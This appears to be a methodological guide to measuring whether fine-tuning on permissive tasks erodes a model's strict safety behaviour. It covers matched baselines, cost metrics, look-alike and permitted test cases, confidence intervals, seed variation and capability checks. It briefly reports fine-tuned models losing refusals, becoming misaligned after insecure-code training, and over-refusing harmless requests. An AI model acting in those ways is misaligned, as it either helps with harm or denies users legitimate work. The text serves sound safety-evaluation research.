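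The neutral data should also be about as new to the model as the permissive data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on ordinary questions, once with human-written answers and once with the model's own. Training on its own answers damaged safety much less. Neutral data written by the model itself would therefore make the permissive data look more harmful than it is. Wang and colleagues found that training a model to answer harmless requests it initially refuses can weaken its refusals, so neutral data containing such requests would make the permissive data look less harmful than it is.

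Datasets with the same number of examples can contain different amounts of data. Fraser and colleagues took 14,624 examples from each of two datasets, but OpenAI charged $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on one and $17.42 on the other, because the first contained more tokens. The engineer should match tokens and training steps, and train all three models on the strict examples the same number of times.

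A company's fine-tuning service may add its own safeguards. Fraser and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, unlike the open models they tested, became safer after fine-tuning, and they suspect that OpenAI's safeguards were the reason. A developer who uses such a service should train all the comparison models through it.

Results also depend on when training stops. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. Wang and colleagues instead trained a small Llama model on requests that ended in alarming words, and its compliance with harmful requests rose early and then largely disappeared. The engineer should therefore compare the models at several matching checkpoints.

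### Violation rate, excess cost and mean cost

When a task has a numeric budget, an engineer can measure safety in three ways. Let G be the cost of one episode and B the task's budget.

- Mean cost is the average of G.
- The violation rate is the share of episodes in which G is greater than B.
- Excess cost is the average of max(0, G − B), which counts episodes within the budget as zero.

Excess cost is the violation rate multiplied by the average overrun in episodes that break the budget, so a model can break its budget less often and still have a higher excess cost.

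Mean cost can hide violations. Suppose the budget is 10, the strict-only policy has a cost of 9 in each of four episodes, and the joint policy has costs of 0, 0, 0 and 30. The joint policy has the lower mean cost, 7.5 against 9, but it exceeds the budget in a quarter of its episodes and has a mean excess cost of 5.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) reports such disagreements in practice. The paper tests policies that adapt to an unfamiliar task from experience, without changing their weights. In two of the tasks, simulated robots earn reward for running but incur cost above a hidden speed limit. The baseline, Safe AD, receives its remaining budget as an input. The new method, A-Lag, also penalises actions with a high predicted cost, making them less likely. The strength of this penalty is a Lagrange multiplier that A-Lag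 updates after each episode. The last column of the table is excess cost divided by the violation rate.

| Robot and method | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, Safe AD | 3.70 | 0.123 | 2.46 | 20 |
| Half-cheetah, A-Lag | 3.59 | 0.158 | 1.99 | 13 |
| Ant, A-Lag with multiplier fixed at zero | 3.54 | 0.210 | 1.56 | 7 |
| Ant, A-Lag | 4.08 | 0.184 | 2.23 | 12 |

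On the half-cheetah, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD but broke its budget more often. On the ant, the multiplier cut the violation rate from 0.210 to 0.184, but excess cost rose from 1.56 to 2.23 because the remaining violations were larger. Looking only at the violation rate would hide that increase, and whether the change is an improvement depends on the task. If a small overrun is harmless and a large one kills someone, excess cost matters more, and the worst episodes need a separate check.

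A language model's mean cost is only the share of its replies that are forbidden, so the engineer also needs to score how harmful each reply is. In one of Fraser and colleagues' tests, a user asked for insults to use against a relative. The judge counted replies from two models as compliance, but one was a harmless remark about the economy that scored 0.04 out of 1 for toxicity, and the other was a list of insults that scored 0.90.

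A model's refusal rate and the harmfulness of its answers can also change independently. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) tested several defences against harmful fine-tuning. Refusals fell sharply with all of them, but a score that counts harmful keywords also fell with two. The paper attributes this to the weakness of keyword matching, and reports the refusal rate together with a score from OpenAI's moderation system. The two measures could still diverge with a better harm score, because a model may refuse less often but give milder answers, or refuse as often as before but give more harmful ones.

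### Three groups of test cases

Evaluators should test every model on three groups of cases, with separate results for each. One group, ordinary strict cases, contains typical examples of the strict task, such as a busy town street or a plain request for a poison recipe.

Look-alike cases fall under the strict rules but resemble the permissive task. For the car, one could be an empty four-lane road inside the town, and for the language model, it could be a request for a working poison recipe inside a short story. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can behave well on ordinary prompts and still misbehave on prompts that resemble its training data, so look-alike cases need their own group.

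Permitted cases come from the permissive task, such as driving on an open highway or writing a scene in which a villain threatens the hero. Without them, a model that refuses everything would pass the test. Excessive refusal is a real risk because safety training can make models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Kwon and colleagues' results include a similar case in a control task, a grid world with a hidden goal. The Constrained Decision Transformer broke its budget in 10.8% of episodes, compared with 22.9% for Safe AD. But it had not learned to find the goal, and its average final reward was 0.01, compared with 0.89 for Safe AD.

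Where possible, the developer should create the look-alike cases by rewriting the ordinary ones. If a model refuses 300 plain requests but answers some of them inside a story, the story must have caused the difference, apart from chance variation between replies. The developer should also keep some look-alike cases out of development. If the developer trains the model on prompts it failed and then tests it on the same prompts, a better result would show only that the model has learned those prompts.

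### How many trials

Suppose the neutral-data model gives 2 forbidden replies to 400 strict prompts and the joint model gives 14 to another 400. The rates are 0.5% and 3.5%, a rise of 3.0 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.035 × 0.965 / 400 + 0.005 × 0.995 / 400) ≈ 0.0098,

or 0.98 points. The 95% interval is 3.0 ± 1.96 × 0.98, or about 1.1 to 4.9 points. Because this interval excludes zero, an unlucky choice of prompts is an unlikely explanation for the rise.

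In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that this formula makes intervals too narrow in small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. One of the better methods they mention, by Newcombe, gives an interval of 1.1 to 5.3 points for the example, so the choice of method hardly matters with 400 prompts per model. It matters more with fewer prompts. If the models had given 0 and 3 forbidden replies to 100 prompts each, the rise would again be 3 points, but Newcombe's interval would run from −1.2 to 8.5 points and the test would be inconclusive.

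Giving both models the same prompts usually makes the comparison more precise, because some prompts are harder than others for every model. If the joint model's 14 failures include the two prompts that the neutral-data model failed, the usual formula for paired data narrows the interval to about 1.3 to 4.7 points.

When a test finds no violations, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. But a model with a true violation rate of 1% has a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9% chance of passing 300 independent trials without a violation. In general, after n trials without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials.

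*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same rule for medical studies and adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. Similarly, finding no violations on 300 ordinary prompts is weak evidence about how the model handles look-alike prompts.

Ten replies to each of 30 prompts don't count as 300 independent trials, because replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for this clustering gives confidence intervals that are too narrow in small tests. They recommend a Bayesian method that models the clusters.

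Collecting several replies to each prompt is still useful. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 replies to each prompt, across four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. For 18–28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the judge's verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Some of these changes came from the judge rather than the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge found changes on 32% of prompts and another on 27%.

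Changes in replies that go in both directions partly cancel in an average, so testing more prompts usually improves an estimated rate more than collecting more replies to each prompt. Repeated replies matter most when a single forbidden reply would be serious. If a model answers a particular bomb-making request 5% of the time, one reply has a 5% chance of revealing the problem and ten replies have a 40% chance. Larsen recommends one reply per prompt if the model always picks the most likely next token, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The engineer should test at the temperatures that users will have.

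### Variation between training runs

An uncertainty interval calculated from two trained models accounts only for the choice of prompts and the randomness of replies. Retraining the models with a different random seed, which can change the order of the training examples, may move the result beyond that range.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary datasets, training five copies of each model on each dataset. After four passes through Dolly, one of the datasets, the five copies of Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% to 82% of 440 unsafe requests, although only the seed differed. This 9-point gap was the most extreme case in the study, but it is three times the 3-point rise in the worked example.

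A single seed can also lead to the wrong conclusion about whether an effect exists. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and another three with only one.

Kwon and colleagues' results varied even more. On the ant task, training Safe AD on data with varied budgets instead of one large budget changed the violation rate by +8.4, −13.5 and +30.0 percentage points in three seeds. The increase in the ant's mean cost under A-Lag's multiplier also came mostly from one seed, where the change was +1.45, compared with +0.22 and −0.06 in the other two.

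The engineer should therefore train every comparison model with several seeds, calculate the difference for each seed, and treat those differences as the data. Suppose five seeds give rises of 3.0, 0.5, 4.5, 1.0 and 2.5 points. The mean is 2.3, and a 95% t-interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.3, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance in training or testing. With only the first two seeds, the interval would extend about 16 points on either side of their mean, which is too wide to be useful.

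Training three models with five seeds each takes 15 runs, which is expensive if the models are large. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh single runs of five models against five runs of one model. Repeated runs of one model are more useful to a developer who has to approve that model.

### Why safety scores need capability scores

Fine-tuning can make the safety test unreliable. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets and gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. One dataset, ARC, consists of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. After Qwen-3-4B was fine-tuned on ARC, its accuracy on those questions rose from 78% to 87%, while the share of its replies that an automated judge classified as harmful rose from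 27% to 49%.

Models trained on ARC had started to answer the safety questions with single letters too. The judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, which contributed to the apparent severe loss of safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the perplexity of the replies, which is high when another language model finds the text improbable. High perplexity is a reason to read the replies before trusting the safety score. A model can also look safer than it is because it has lost a skill. For example, it may agree to write an exploit but no longer be able to write one that works. If further training restores the skill, the model's willingness may become dangerous again.

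The choice of benchmark and judge can reverse a conclusion about whether training made a model safer. After training on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B looked much safer than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general instructions, its share of harmful replies fell between the first and fifth pass through the data, but the share of requests it complied with rose.

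This may help explain why the two studies disagree about longer training. Fraser and colleagues found that safety got worse or stayed poor as training continued. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, harmful replies generally increased during the first one or two passes and then declined, so the two largest models ended about where they had started. The earlier study mainly counted compliance and the later one mainly counted harmful content, but the models, datasets and training settings also differed.

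The score at which a judge counts a reply as misaligned affects the measured rate of misalignment more than it affects comparisons between models. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* varied this threshold from 50 to 90. The rates changed, but the difference between models before and after fine-tuning kept the same pattern across three tasks and four models. An engineer should choose the threshold before testing and use it for every model.

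Capability scores also show how much a remedy reduces performance. SafeLoRA limits how far fine-tuning can move a model away from its safety training. After ordinary fine-tuning on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B had 68.5% accuracy and 6.9% harmful replies. The safest SafeLoRA version had 2.5% harmful replies but only 49.7% accuracy. Another version kept most of the safety gain, with 3.2% harmful replies and 67.8% accuracy. Someone who compared only the safety scores would have chosen the safest version, despite its 19-point loss of accuracy.

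### From results to next steps

The table is best read from the top, because problems in the first rows can produce misleading patterns in later rows. "Worse" means the difference holds across seeds and its interval excludes zero.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds disagree, or the interval includes both zero and a rise too large to accept | Too little evidence | Add training seeds if results vary between runs, otherwise add prompts |
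| The harm score rises and replies become incoherent | The judge misreads the replies, or the model has lost ability | Read a sample, then repeat the test with a suitable format or judge |
| The strict-only model already breaks the limit | The method has not taught the strict rules | Fix strict training before changing the permissive data |
| The neutral-data and joint models are equally worse than the strict-only model | Ordinary forgetting | Add strict examples, lower the learning rate or stop training earlier |
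| The joint model is worse than the neutral-data model on ordinary strict cases | Broad leakage, through missing task information or shared weights | Add a clear task label or marker; if leakage persists, move the permissive behaviour to a separate adapter |
| The joint model is worse only on look-alikes | The model has learned too broad a cue for permission | Add strict examples that resemble permissive ones, then test on new look-alikes |
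| The violation rate falls but excess cost rises | Fewer but larger violations | Inspect the worst episodes and block or penalise severe actions |
| Strict cases are safe, but the model also refuses permitted ones or drives too cautiously | Strictness has spread, or the model cannot tell the tasks apart | Add permitted examples and a clearer task label |
| The joint model is no worse on either strict group, its violation rates are acceptably low even at the top of their intervals, and it handles permitted cases well | Any remaining leakage is too small for the test to detect | Approve the model for the conditions tested, and repeat the test after any further training |
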